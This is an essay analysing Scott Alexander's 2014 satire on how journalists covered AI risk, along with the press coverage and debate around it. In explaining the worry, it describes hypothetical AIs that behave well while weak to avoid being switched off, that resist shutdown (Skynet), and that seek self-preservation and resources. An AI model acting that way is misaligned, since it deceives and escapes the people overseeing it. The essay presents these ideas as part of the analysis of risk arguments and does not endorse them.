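# Scott Alexander's satire "If the Media Reported on Other Dangers Like It Does AI Risk"

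## The post and the summer of 2014

*If The Media Reported On Other Dangers Like It Does AI Risk* is a satirical blog post that Scott Alexander published on Slate Star Codex on 26 August 2014, though later references sometimes give the year as 2016. It has a two-sentence preface and nine mock news items, which total about 360 words without the preface. The items deal with terrorism, climate change (twice), nuclear war, economic collapse, an asteroid, a hurricane, a Russian invasion of Ukraine and a plague. AI risk here means the possibility that a very capable AI system escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. Alexander thought journalists wrote about it in ways that would look ridiculous in a story about any other danger, and he satirized their habits by applying them to other dangers.

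AI appears only in the title. Alexander takes the pattern of a news story about AI, replaces AI with another danger, and leaves the reader to notice whether the pattern still looks sensible. An item about nuclear war, for example, ends with the jobs the bombs would eliminate. He gives no hint of which AI story he had in mind, so readers needed to have seen the originals. One commenter who explained the items to the others needed help with the one about the hurricane.

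Scott Alexander is the pen name of Scott Alexander Siskind, an American psychiatrist who started the blog Slate Star Codex in February 2013 and wrote there about medicine, philosophy, politics and the future. The blog became one of the main gathering places of the rationalist community, a loose movement of people who want to reason better, many of whom worry about AI. Alexander shared that worry and wrote the satire as a participant in the debate.

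Alexander begins the bracketed preface by saying that he did not get the idea from Robert Wiblin's recent Facebook post on the same topic, though he acknowledges the coincidence. Wiblin, who was active in effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good), expressed delight in the comments at being mentioned as someone who had not inspired the satire.

Alexander then concedes that the media had done "a much better job than I expected" and deserved some credit, but says he will "snark anyway". If we take this concession seriously, the nine items that follow don't describe the coverage as a whole. He names no newspaper or journalist and doesn't estimate how often the habits he mocks turned up. This leaves the narrower claim that some journalists had these habits, and that the habits are bad whatever the danger.

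Examples of the better sort of coverage are easy to find. Bloomberg View's *Intelligent machines raise real concerns with smart people* (2014), an editorial that a Hawaiian newspaper reprinted two weeks before the post, called for common guidelines on experiments with AI and floated international cooperation on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The editors also told readers not to panic. (They did finish on Frankenstein's monster.)

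### What the worried people were claiming

Twelve days before Alexander's post, Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, explained the worry about AI to a general audience in *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* (2014). He began with the Terminator, which he described as strong, armoured and relentless but lacking the one property that people should worry about, extreme intelligence.

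Armstrong explained why intelligence would be the dangerous part by comparing humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, yet there are billions of humans with an industrial civilisation and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees with simple wooden tools, and the survival of many species now depends on what humans decide. A computer program that reached the human level would have further advantages. It could copy itself, train each copy at computer speed in a different skill, and link the copies together. Armstrong saw many ways it could then gain power, including predicting the stock market, breaking into computers, and giving advice so good that people came to depend on it.

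An AI could cause this kind of harm without malice. Armstrong's example was a spam filter that becomes intelligent and powerful while its task remains to reduce the spam people receive. It could do that by killing all the spammers or shutting down the internet. A person told to "filter out the spam" understands many unspoken conditions, such as not killing anyone, but nobody knows how to write them all down. Even a system that understood what its makers meant might have no motive to do it. Armstrong added that such a system would have reason to behave well while it was still weak, since it could not reach its goal if somebody switched it off.

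The book behind much of this was Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence, in the definition that Miles, in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, took from Bostrom, is any intellect that outperforms the human one in every field. Miles Brundage, who reviewed the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), picked out two theses that carry the central argument:

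- The *orthogonality thesis*: more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. An agent as clever as Einstein could, without contradiction, want only to count blades of grass.
- The *instrumental convergence thesis*: agents with very different final goals will tend to want some of the same things along the way, such as staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, getting smarter and acquiring resources.

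Together, these ideas imply that a system with a harmless-sounding goal may still compete with humans for everything humans need. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make more paper clips. Chen (2014) reported in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* that Bostrom devised the example to counter the habit of picturing such machines as particularly clever maths nerds.

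The argument also depends on how fast a system's intelligence grows. Bostrom treats this rate as the effort put into improving the system (optimisation power) divided by the difficulty of improving it (recalcitrance). At first, human developers supply the effort. After a point he calls the *crossover*, the system does most of the work on itself. Each gain in intelligence then adds to the effort behind the next, and growth can keep accelerating unless the difficulty rises just as fast.

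Many well-informed people doubted this step, and Brundage lists several. That July, the economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for having many good mental modules, so there is no one place to improve it and no plausible way for a single project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds it up. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, thought the field might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, which would mean that the recalcitrance could grow too.

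The worried camp's claims about timing and probability were fairly modest, which matters for judging the press. Bostrom thought human-level machine intelligence had a sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later. Armstrong said that neither AI's power nor its danger was certain, but that both were likely enough that nobody should dismiss the risk. They asked for safety research to start early because it might take a long time. Brundage complained that article after article "debunked" the worry by listing things that current AI could not do, which doesn't answer people who have already said that the dangerous systems may be decades away.

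### Two things called AI

Part of the trouble was the word "AI", which to most researchers in 2014 meant what people worried about AI risk called narrow AI, a system that does one kind of task. Bostrom did not dispute that only such systems existed. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), an interview with his publisher, Oxford University Press, he described existing AIs as mostly specialised, and gave chess, search rankings, speech transcription and inventory management as examples. Many existing systems beat humans at their one task. His book, though, was about a system with general intelligence, which did not exist yet and would be able to work on any problem a person can, and eventually do better.

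The first commenter under Alexander's post didn't really blame the press, and thought much of the coverage reported what journalists found when they looked into AI. In the commenter's account, most computer scientists in the field discuss AI's dangers as they would those of any technology. The commenter said that only a few people, mostly outside the academic mainstream, talk about an existential risk, meaning a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

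This seems right, if incomplete. A researcher who builds speech recognisers can truthfully say that nothing in the laboratory is about to take over the world. Even if a reporter quotes that accurately, readers will think an expert has answered Bostrom, when the researcher was only talking about speech recognisers.

Some of the researchers understood the distinction and were still unimpressed. That November, a robotics researcher told readers of Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) to relax. He argued that people were afraid because they misunderstood what kind of progress the field was making and how far it was from machines with intentions of their own, good or bad. He also remarked that the prominent people sounding the alarm worked in technology but not in AI. That was true of Elon Musk but not of Stuart Russell, the co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: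 A Modern Approach*, who had put his name to one of the first warnings of the year.

### How AI risk got into the news

British newspapers had touched on AI risk before 2014. Brigitte Nerlich's *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023) used a news database search to trace the first British article containing both terms to 2007. When the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened at Cambridge in 2012, some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies.

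Nerlich's next landmark is 1 May 2014, when The Independent ran an article by the physicist Stephen Hawking together with Russell and two more physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The occasion was *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film with Johnny Depp then in cinemas. The four scientists began by saying that the film made it tempting to dismiss the idea of highly intelligent machines as science fiction, and that doing so could be the worst mistake in history. They discussed autonomous weapons and economic upheaval before turning to the longer-term question of whether anyone could control AI at all. They also complained that hardly anybody outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on it.

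They illustrated this with a substitution of their own, nearly four months before Alexander's. They asked whether humanity, if a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, would reply that the aliens should call when they got here and that the lights would be on. They wrote that this was more or less the response to AI.

The Independent's headline for the article began with Hawking's name alone, though he was one of four authors. The website io9 then announced that Hawking had said AI could be our "worst mistake in history", but in the article the mistake is to *dismiss* the idea of highly intelligent machines. In the same news cycle, Miles Klee complained in *Stephen Hawking did not just predict the end of civilization* that one measured column had sent people into a panic, and that io9 might as well have put the "could" in italics.

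*Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July and in the United States in September. Although dense, it became a New York Times best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). But Alexander wrote his post in August, before the American edition was out, so most American readers who had heard of Bostrom's argument by then had probably heard it from a journalist or from Elon Musk.

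Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter on 3 August and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second tweet he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" (a boot loader is a small program that starts a larger one). The Christian Science Monitor put Musk's name and the nuclear comparison in its headline, and reported that users shared or favourited the first tweet thousands of times.

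Neither tweet mentions robots, but *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) put them in its headline. It introduced Musk as a man people compare to a comic-book hero, and AI as the new villain he was worried about. At ABC News, *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (Newcomb, 2014) opened with the claim that Musk feared AI most, ahead of nuclear war. Musk himself had been more careful and written "potentially." Both articles did name the book.

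On 19 August the news site Vox published an interview with Bostrom by Dylan Matthews, under the headline *Oxford professor thinks artificial intelligence will destroy us all* (2014). Matthews summarized the argument fairly. Machines might exceed human intelligence and then increase their own. They could cure diseases and free people from work, but they would probably not remain tools, and their goals might be incompatible with human survival. Matthews then referred readers to the Terminator films for how that would play out, although Armstrong had explained five days earlier that the risk was nothing like them.

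The headline travelled further than the summary. Ron Czapala (2014) posted it the same day, with the opening lines, on a forum for electronics hobbyists, and the first reply was that most residents of Oxford consider such professors "wazzocks". (The thread then settled into a fairly earnest discussion of consciousness, cats and crows.)

Vox also ran a rebuttal by Timothy B. Lee, who was partly responding to the interview, according to Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014). Alexander posted his nine items a week after the interview, and several early comments on the post were about Lee.

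## What each of the nine items mocks

The best guide to the jokes is a comment under the post on Slate Star Codex. A reader called Daniel H listed what was wrong with each kind of story, and Alexander thanked him. The comment's eight points cover every item except the invasion of Ukraine.

The real articles below are examples of the habits the post mocks, but there is no evidence that Alexander based a particular joke on any of them, and several were published after the post.

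### Item 1: terrorists from an action film

One item is about an Islamic terrorist group taking over a failed state. The fictional reporter calls this a staple of action movies and Tom Clancy thrillers, then adds that some experts think it could soon become fact. The item mocks the habit of introducing a danger through films about it, when a film about an event isn't evidence that the event will or won't happen.

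Daniel H took the item to mean that what happens in a movie can't happen in real life, and replied that cell phones also appeared on television first. His reading is a bit stronger than the joke, since the mock reporter allows that the plot may come true. But because the experts appear after the movie plot, they seem to be vouching for a thriller. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* gave rationalists their name for the underlying mistake. It describes bringing up advanced AI and hearing about the Terminator, the Matrix or Asimov's robots more than half the time.

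Journalists did a lot of this in November 2012, when Cambridge announced its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) told readers that the centre would "(believe it or not)" study a robot takeover, "Terminator style". SiliconANGLE called such fears the "hallmark of dozens of sci-fi flicks". Under *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), a post on the rationalist forum Less Wrong, one reader went through 16 of the news stories. Eleven mentioned the Terminator in the text and eight had a picture from the films. (The 16 were a hand-picked selection, so the proportions are only a rough guide.)

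Some writers, including Armstrong and Chen, open with the film robot to dismiss it. Chen dismissed the "evil robot overlord" in her first sentence and introduced the paper clips in her second.

Others think this correction is mistaken. In *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, skluug (2022) argued that the films and the real worry rest on the same two premises, that people may build an AI more powerful than they are and that it may not share their goals. Critics of the comparison usually complain that the films' machines hate humanity, as the journalist Kelsey Piper did on a podcast in 2021, but skluug found no hatred in the scripts. In the first film, the military computer Skynet starts a nuclear war because it classes all people as a threat. In the second, it fights back when its operators try to shut it down. This is close to the instrumental convergence thesis, in which a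 system protects its own existence because it can't reach its goal otherwise.

Matthew Yglesias, who had been interviewing Piper on that podcast, sided with skluug. In *The case for Terminator analogies* (2022), he recommended Skynet as an introduction to AI risk for people who will never read *Superintelligence*, a book he admitted he had skimmed.

skluug also had an example that is awkward for Alexander. The philosopher Toby Ord credited the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, together with a comet that hit Jupiter, with helping to win political support for defending the Earth against asteroids. So films have helped people take a different danger seriously. The defence makes a good case that the comparison is fair and sometimes useful, but even an accurate film is no evidence for its own plot.

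### Item 2: carbon dioxide is "not that high yet"

The second item describes a warning that carbon dioxide could set off runaway warming if it reaches 500 parts per million. "More conservative scientists" then tell laypeople not to worry, because levels are not that high yet. They are right about the current level, but it is a mistake to offer that as reassurance, because a measurement taken today doesn't show where a rising quantity will be later. In 2014 the real level was just under 400 and rising by about two a year, a rate at which it would reach 500 in roughly half a century.

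Brundage had made the same complaint about articles that listed what current AI couldn't do. The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines* is a mild case. It says the machines "are not on the verge of taking over", though Bostrom and Armstrong had never said they were.

The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, from December 2014, does this better. Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". For a less gloomy view, the BBC went to Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who said that researchers were a long way from having the computing power or algorithms needed for full AI. The BBC also reported that he expected full AI within the next few decades, the kind of qualification that Alexander's conservative scientists leave out.

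### Item 3: nuclear war also costs jobs

In one item, a reporter writes that a large nuclear war could completely destroy civilisation, and that if the bombs hit manufacturing centres, thousands of people could lose their jobs. This mocks coverage that includes a small harm the larger one would make meaningless, since, as Daniel H put it, nobody will be unemployed if nobody is left.

Electronic Design opened its summary of Timothy B. Lee's Vox article by saying that robots may be coming for our jobs, but there is no reason to fear world domination. The BBC's story about Hawking also pairs job losses with existential risk. It mentions that machines could destroy millions of jobs, and in the next sentence quotes Musk calling AI "our biggest existential threat".

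The BBC, however, presented job losses as a short-term concern and Musk's threat as a longer-term one, which makes the joke less damaging than it looks. A nuclear war would cause layoffs and the end of civilisation at the same time, but narrow AI could put people out of work decades before anyone builds the machine Hawking feared, and those people would need an income in the meantime. The joke is fair criticism of journalists who treat lost jobs and extinction as milder and more severe effects of one thing called "AI".

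### Item 4: a late paycheck and a depression

In the fourth item, Alexander tells readers they may not be surprised that analysts expect a depression lasting decades, since their boss once paid them a few days late or the supermarket stopped stocking their favourite cookie. Journalists like to open with something from the reader's own life, but this opening is bad because such annoyances aren't small examples of a depression and give no reason to expect one. Daniel H's AI version was a computer getting 5% faster. In his reply, Alexander returned to the late paycheck and said it was the wrong way to introduce the subject, however unlikely an economic collapse might be.

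Hawking's warning had a similar opening. He was answering a question about his new typing software, which used technology from a smartphone keyboard to learn his habits and suggest words. Hawking himself, not the BBC, made the jump from predictive text to the end of the human race, and he separated the "primitive forms" of AI he found useful from a machine that could match or surpass humans. A reporter who leaves out that distinction makes the mistake that the cookie item mocks.

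### Item 5: the right article under the wrong picture

The fifth item, in square brackets, describes an informative, scientifically rigorous article on climate change under an image of the Statue of Liberty buried in ice, from the disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow*. This is an example of framing, the choice of opening, comparison, picture and emphasis that affects how a reader takes a story, apart from the facts in it. A reader who sees a film still first will tend to treat the facts below it as fiction.

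The coverage of the Cambridge centre has near-perfect examples. The reader who counted the 16 stories noted that The Guardian's text was a short, clear account by the astronomer Martin Rees, one of the centre's founders, with no science fiction in it. The Terminator appeared only in the header. Fox News' *'Terminator center' to open at Cambridge University*, reprinted from The Sun, ran two film stills with a fairly accurate report. In it the philosopher Huw Price, another founder, worried about handing control of the planet to intelligences "simply indifferent to us". Armstrong's spam filter was meant to illustrate that indifference, which is hard to see in a picture of a killer robot.

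A blogger at Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, explained why such pictures keep appearing. Editors want a strong contrast, such as staid old Cambridge and wild future threats. They illustrate it with a familiar image of machines gone wrong, even when the researchers have explained that the real threat is of a different kind. Other outlets copy the story, and the next journalist gets an impression of the subject from that coverage.

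The defence of the Terminator comparison doesn't cover these pictures. skluug and Yglesias defend the comparison to Skynet, which works offscreen, but picture editors choose the android. Yglesias wrote in his newsletter, Slow Boring, that anyone who thought he was warning about a strong android in a leather jacket would understandably think him an idiot. In 2012, a commenter on Less Wrong had already wished that journalists would learn this difference. skluug plausibly replies that people find the film silly largely *because* an AI exterminates humanity in it. If so, a more sober picture would help less than the critics hope.

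Daniel H doubted that this habit had much to do with AI. Irrelevant stock photos are everywhere, and he thought a climate article with that picture probably existed. That makes item 5 poor evidence that the press treated AI risk differently from other dangers, although it still describes a bad habit.

### Item 6: from an asteroid to landslides

In the asteroid item, the mock reporter warns that a giant asteroid could strike at any time, adds that landslides have "already" blocked several major roads, and says geologists think stabilising the nation's cliff faces may be the answer. The reporter has replaced a catastrophe with a much smaller problem, and stabilising cliffs would do nothing to stop an asteroid. Daniel H summed up everything the two dangers have in common as "rocks + gravity = damage".

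The BBC's Hawking story changes the subject in a similar way. After his warning that AI could end the human race, it turns to the dangers of the internet and a warning from the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, about terrorists using the net as a command centre. Hawking had discussed this in the same interview, so it reads more like a digression than the substitution of one danger for another.

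Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) contains a harder case. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, wanted attention on near-term problems, and the article's example is a mortgage company whose learning system digs so deep into an applicant's data that it violates privacy law. Next to human extinction, this looks as minor as a landslide next to an asteroid. But Selman explained that designers give such systems high-level goals and must make sure the systems don't reach them in some dramatically unexpected way. Armstrong's spam filter goes wrong in the same way on a larger scale. Work on the mortgage system might therefore carry over to more powerful ones, whereas work on cliffs won't help deflect an asteroid. Daniel H thought that present computer problems shared nothing with AI risk beyond poor standards of software testing,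 but Selman's example suggests that he went too far.

### Item 7: the meteorology nerds

In this item, "meteorology nerds" who have warned that a major hurricane could form within a week are now turning "their giant brains" to where it will make landfall. One reader, Daniel H, said he couldn't follow it. Another, Army1987, explained that some journalists had mocked people worried about AI as nerds, which has no logical bearing on whether they are right. Daniel H had missed the insult because he took a meteorology nerd to be somebody obsessed with meteorology, and therefore the right person to ask about a hurricane.

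Journalists gave the Cambridge centre several such labels. The Sun used the nickname "Terminator studies", although its story listed climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology among the four threats the centre would study. The Register wrote about "Cambridge boffins", as did ITPro in *Cambridge University boffins to combat rise of the machines*, though British headline writers call all sorts of scientists boffins and often mean it kindly. Maclean's used the oddest label in *Three technophobes join forces to battle the rise of the machines*, since one of the three was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

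The Practical Ethics blogger suggested that labels like these work because people use a "silliness heuristic", a quick judgement from surface features about whether a claim deserves any thought. One such feature is whether taking the claim seriously would make the listener look foolish or associate them with a low-status group. People also extend the judgement from a person to their arguments, so a sound argument seems silly when the person making it looks silly.

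The word "nerds" appeared a year after the satire in the title of a Vox article by Dylan Matthews, which NextBillion excerpted as *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). Matthews had attended an effective altruism conference at Google's California campus and came away worried about how much the attendees discussed AI. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015), he suggested that the dominance of white men from the tech industry was pulling the movement away from problems like global poverty. Alexander responded in Slate Star Codex's *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015), quoting a line in which Matthews blamed the movement's demographics for "intellectual blinders" and an "AI obsession".

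That line is an example of the error in item 7, but the article also contained an argument. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) collects excerpts in which Matthews describes people at the conference reasoning that even a tiny reduction in AI risk beats fighting poverty, because 10^52 future people might otherwise never exist. He objected that this logic could defend just about anything. The strength of that objection doesn't depend on who was at the conference.

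Alexander's response was mostly about whether AI dominated the movement at all. In a survey of 813 effective altruists, 77 had donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the main AI risk charity listed, and 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation. He thought the survey, if anything, overstated interest in AI. One commenter answered that "taking over" describes a trend, which a single survey can't measure.

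### Item 8: the 5th Battalion

Tacticians worry that Russia might invade Ukraine, for example by parachuting in the 5th Battalion at night. The newspaper's experts say that this battalion can't make night-time drops, and the reporter concludes, "Therefore, Russia will not be invading Ukraine." The tacticians gave one example of how an invasion could happen, and the reporter treats refuting the example as refuting the danger. Daniel H's list has nothing on this item. People worried about AI make this mistake somewhat more likely, because anyone who says that an AI could seize power will be asked how and has to answer with examples.

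Several commenters brought up Lee's Vox article, which would make it a natural suspect, but Alexander's text doesn't mention it. Going by Electronic Design's summary, Lee gave five reasons why machines won't rule the world:

1. Real intelligence takes more than computing power. A brilliant English speaker locked in a room with stacks of books about Chinese would never become fluent, because fluency comes from dealing with Chinese speakers. Most of what it takes to solve hard problems isn't in any text.
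2. Machines depend on people for energy, materials and repairs. Robots that could do all this work would be so complex that they would need more robots to service them, and so on without end. Life gets around the problem with the cell, which copies itself, and robots have nothing like it.
3. Scientists won't manage to emulate a human brain in a computer. Neurons are analog, and slight errors in modelling each one could make the whole model wildly wrong, as small errors do in a weather simulation.
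4. Power comes from relationships more than from intelligence. Scientists and chess prodigies don't run societies. Taking over the world would require the help of thousands of people, and a computer would be no better at enlisting them than a human scientist.
5. Intelligence will lose value as it becomes abundant, and the most valuable things will be scarce ones such as land, energy and minerals.

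Only the argument about brain emulation resembles the 5th Battalion. If Lee is right about neurons, he has ruled out one route to superintelligence, but Bostrom's book discusses others, including AI that doesn't copy a brain. Some commenters didn't think he had ruled out even that one. One pointed out that forecasting the actual weather is hard, but it's much easier to build a model whose weather a person in a sealed bunker couldn't tell from the real thing. An emulated brain would only need to be convincing in that way.

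The rest of Lee's case is more general and doesn't make the error that item 8 mocks. The claim about relationships, for instance, applies to every plan for taking over the world. Its weakness is that it assumes a superintelligence would be about as persuasive as a scientist, when Bostrom defines it as better than humans in every field. A commenter called gattsuru parodied the claim by arguing that communist uprisings can't be dangerous, since communists lack powerful connections and experience of ruling. Lee's prediction about land, energy and minerals fits Bostrom's theory. An AI with almost any goal would want resources, and if they become the most valuable things in the world, humans have more to lose.

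A later example fits the joke better. Yglesias noted that the BBC had reassured readers in 2019 that AI was far from being able to control a body. He called this a red herring because Skynet did its damage by launching missiles.

### Item 9: a fascinating plague

The last item describes a plague that kills everyone who catches it, has no treatment and can cross a continent in days. The reporter looks forward to further academic discussion and calls the plague "certainly fascinating" for anyone interested in microbiology. The item mocks reporters who accept that a danger is deadly but treat it as a matter of specialist interest. Daniel H added that perhaps somebody would eventually synthesise the plague so people could study it more.

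Selman took something like this tone in Popular Science while attacking alarmist reporting. He thought that "a few people" should work on superintelligence, and compared this to theoretical physicists calculating the effects of some cosmic cataclysm as a pure research question. Unlike the plague reporter, he hadn't accepted that the danger was real. He doubted that an AI could improve itself explosively, because even unlimited resources don't produce exponential growth in what a system can do. If he was right, assigning a few people was sensible.

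The magazine's writer went further than Selman's doubts justified, concluding that there was nothing to safeguard against until somebody showed that this apocalypse was feasible in principle. Practical Ethics had already considered a large asteroid that might or might not hit the Earth, with experts giving very different odds. Most people would happily pay astronomers to find out, even if the odds looked low, because they would need to know whether to act. Unlike a cosmic cataclysm, AI is also something people are trying to build.

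Popular Science soon had to update its article. The writer had been responding to coverage of a different open letter, in which the Future of Life Institute set out research priorities for AI. The institute was more eager for immediate action than the article had said, and Musk had just committed $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial.

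## Objections to the comparison

Alexander never sets out an argument in the post, but the jokes depend on one:

1. A way of reporting that would be absurd for one serious danger is a bad way to report any serious danger.
2. Some journalists report AI risk in that way.
3. Those journalists therefore report AI risk badly.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the general rule is too strong. A hurricane story should tell people when to leave town, but the same advice would be ridiculous in a story about climate change. Substituting another danger for AI therefore works only when the reason a pattern of reporting is absurd for that danger also applies to AI.

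### AI is unlike the other dangers

A commenter called Bugmaster accused Alexander of playing "a little fast-and-loose" with his examples, and sorted them into three groups:

- Events that are happening now or have happened in the past two years, such as Islamic terrorism, hurricanes, global warming and local economic crashes.
- Events from further back that left very good evidence, such as asteroid impacts, global crashes and plagues.
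- Events that may lie ahead but work in ways people understand well enough to predict the effects, such as nuclear war and, again, asteroids and plagues.

Bugmaster put the singularity (a runaway growth of machine intelligence) in none of these groups, arguing that it isn't happening, that it never has, and that nobody understands how it would work. Bugmaster thought Alexander was complaining that the press mocks AI risk but takes seriously other risks that are exactly like it.

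Daniel H, by contrast, wrote that the comparisons don't require AI to be the same kind of danger, because the point is that the arguments and reporting techniques "prove too much", meaning that the same reasoning would also establish something plainly false. If "it isn't here yet" were a good reason to relax about AI, it would also be a good reason to relax about carbon dioxide, and he remarked that not even people who deny global warming say that. He also noticed that Alexander had left out a common type of article, whose basic claim is that nobody can create a computer with a soul. That claim is about AI itself, so it doesn't involve a reporting habit that could be applied to an asteroid.

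Alexander agreed with Daniel H that the issue was whether journalists reacted appropriately to AI, not how likely it was. Bugmaster conceded the point about the late paycheck but insisted that likelihood should determine how much coverage a danger gets. Bugmaster argued that global warming is everyone's problem because it is already happening, while gamma-ray bursts (violent flashes of radiation from deep space) are so unlikely to affect us that they interest only the people who study them, and nobody expects newspapers to cover them much.

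I think Alexander is right about how to write a story and Bugmaster is right about how many stories to write, but a few of the nine items depend on both questions.

Items 3 (the layoffs), 4 (the late paycheck), 5 (the mismatched picture), 6 (the landslides), 7 (the insult) and 8 (the 5th Battalion) all contain mistakes, however unlikely the danger is. Even someone who gives nuclear war one chance in a million shouldn't write as if layoffs made the end of civilisation worse.

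Opening with a film (item 1) and treating the danger with mild curiosity (item 9) may suit a remote danger. Readers may know such a danger only from a film, so a reporter can reasonably start there. Mild curiosity is the normal tone for reports on gamma-ray bursts, though it is grotesque in a report on a plague with no treatment. These two jokes therefore work best on readers who already think that AI risk deserves worry.

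The comparison in item 2 is weaker than it looks. The joke works because scientists measure carbon dioxide every year and anyone can extend the line, but in 2014 AI had no agreed measure of that kind, as the comments on Slate Star Codex show. When Moshe Zadka cited the exponential improvement of computer hardware, Michael R replied that riding a horse is faster than walking, but that doesn't mean we will soon be exploring the centre of the galaxy. Matt C asked whether anybody had marked out milestones on the path to AI. Someone sent him a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that nobody could be confident either that AI would arrive within 30 years or that it would take more than 100, which he summarised as "we have no real idea".

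A scientist who said in 2014 that AI was "not there yet" wasn't making the obvious mistake that the satire's carbon dioxide scientists make. The remark was still poor reassurance, because not knowing how far away something is gives no reason to think it is far.

Bugmaster's rule about coverage also leaves out how bad the danger would be. Huw Price, who helped found the Cambridge centre, argued in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He estimated that commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggested that figure as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from a technology that might threaten the species. He was criticising a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. He doubted that the journal's editors had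 the expertise to be anywhere near certain enough to dismiss the risk.

Anyone can abuse the principle by inventing a huge catastrophe, attaching a tiny probability and demanding attention. Price accepts this, but replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Bugmaster, who called the event "vanishingly unlikely", would reject those numbers. The dispute is then about which probability is right, and a newspaper can't settle that by assuming the lowest estimate.

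Two habits that Alexander mocks, mentioning jobs and opening with the reader's own life, also have a practical defence. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) argues that campaigns centred on extinction haven't produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the message to their own lives. It reports that, in tests on 1,063 people, concern about AI rose when the message was about nearby harms, such as disruption to employment, relationships and mental health. An editor who wants readers to care about AI therefore has a reason to mention jobs. But a reader who finishes the article worried about redundancy hasn't learned anything about losing control of AI, so this defence doesn't justify the sentence in item 3.

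### The press treats every danger this way

A commenter called jason objected that the examples "pretty much seem like how the media do report on these things". Another, Paul Torek, thought that anyone who doubted that such bad reasoning was common hadn't read enough mass media.

If jason and the other commenters are right that the media covers other dangers this way too, the habits are still bad and the conclusion about AI coverage stands, but the title is wrong to suggest that AI gets special treatment. The objection is also a problem for the method, because substitution relies on the reader finding the pattern strange in a story about a hurricane. Many readers did find it strange, which is some evidence against jason, though readers of Alexander's blog were a friendly audience. Nobody in the thread counted articles to check how common the pattern is.

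Erik Sofge, who wrote the January 2015 article in Popular Science, gave an example of bad coverage of another danger. The scare that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might produce a black hole and destroy the planet had overshadowed the machine's real significance. But the press had taken that remote danger too seriously, and Sofge thought it was doing the same with AI.

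### Coverage was alarmist

Sofge was writing about the Future of Life Institute's open letter on research priorities, which followed a three-day conference in Puerto Rico where about 70 researchers discussed AI safety with no reporters present. He found the letter "pretty bloodless", with nothing darker than a reference to "potential pitfalls". He complained that news outlets still presented it as a call to protect humanity from machines, and he singled out the headlines at CNET and BBC News, calling the BBC's a "falsehood". Neither outlet had quoted anyone who worked on the letter. According to Sofge, reporters instead used old remarks by Musk and Hawking, then added a headline that made readers think of androids stomping on skulls.

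The people he interviewed were unhappy too. Selman said that the popular press "goes for this really extreme angle", when the letter was meant to calm the hysteria. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. She had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people. Her complaint is more awkward for Alexander than Selman's, because her institute took AI risk seriously and still thought the coverage was overdone.

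However, the update Sofge had to add weakens his case, because he had understated the institute's concern while criticizing other journalists for alarmism.

Two months later, Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* reported that researchers were worried about the fear-mongering. Bengio thought it could drive away investors and students, and that "crazy people" who believed the claims might target researchers. These would be serious harms, and Alexander's post doesn't consider them. But the article also has several of the habits he mocks. It calls Musk and Hawking "humankind's most prominent geeks" and reassures readers that the field is a long way from building anything worrying. It also uses alarming language that makes the two men's worry easier to dismiss, because a fear of AI that "enslaves and slaughters" people sounds like a film.

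For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Fast and Horvitz collected every New York Times article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than 3 million in all, and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how pessimistic or optimistic it was about the future of AI, and marked any hopes or concerns it expressed from a list.

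Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Loss of control, the concern closest to AI risk, came up 231 times in 30 years. That count is generous, because one worker's vote out of three was enough to count a mention. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs counted were mistakes. Yet the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control had more than tripled since the 1980s.

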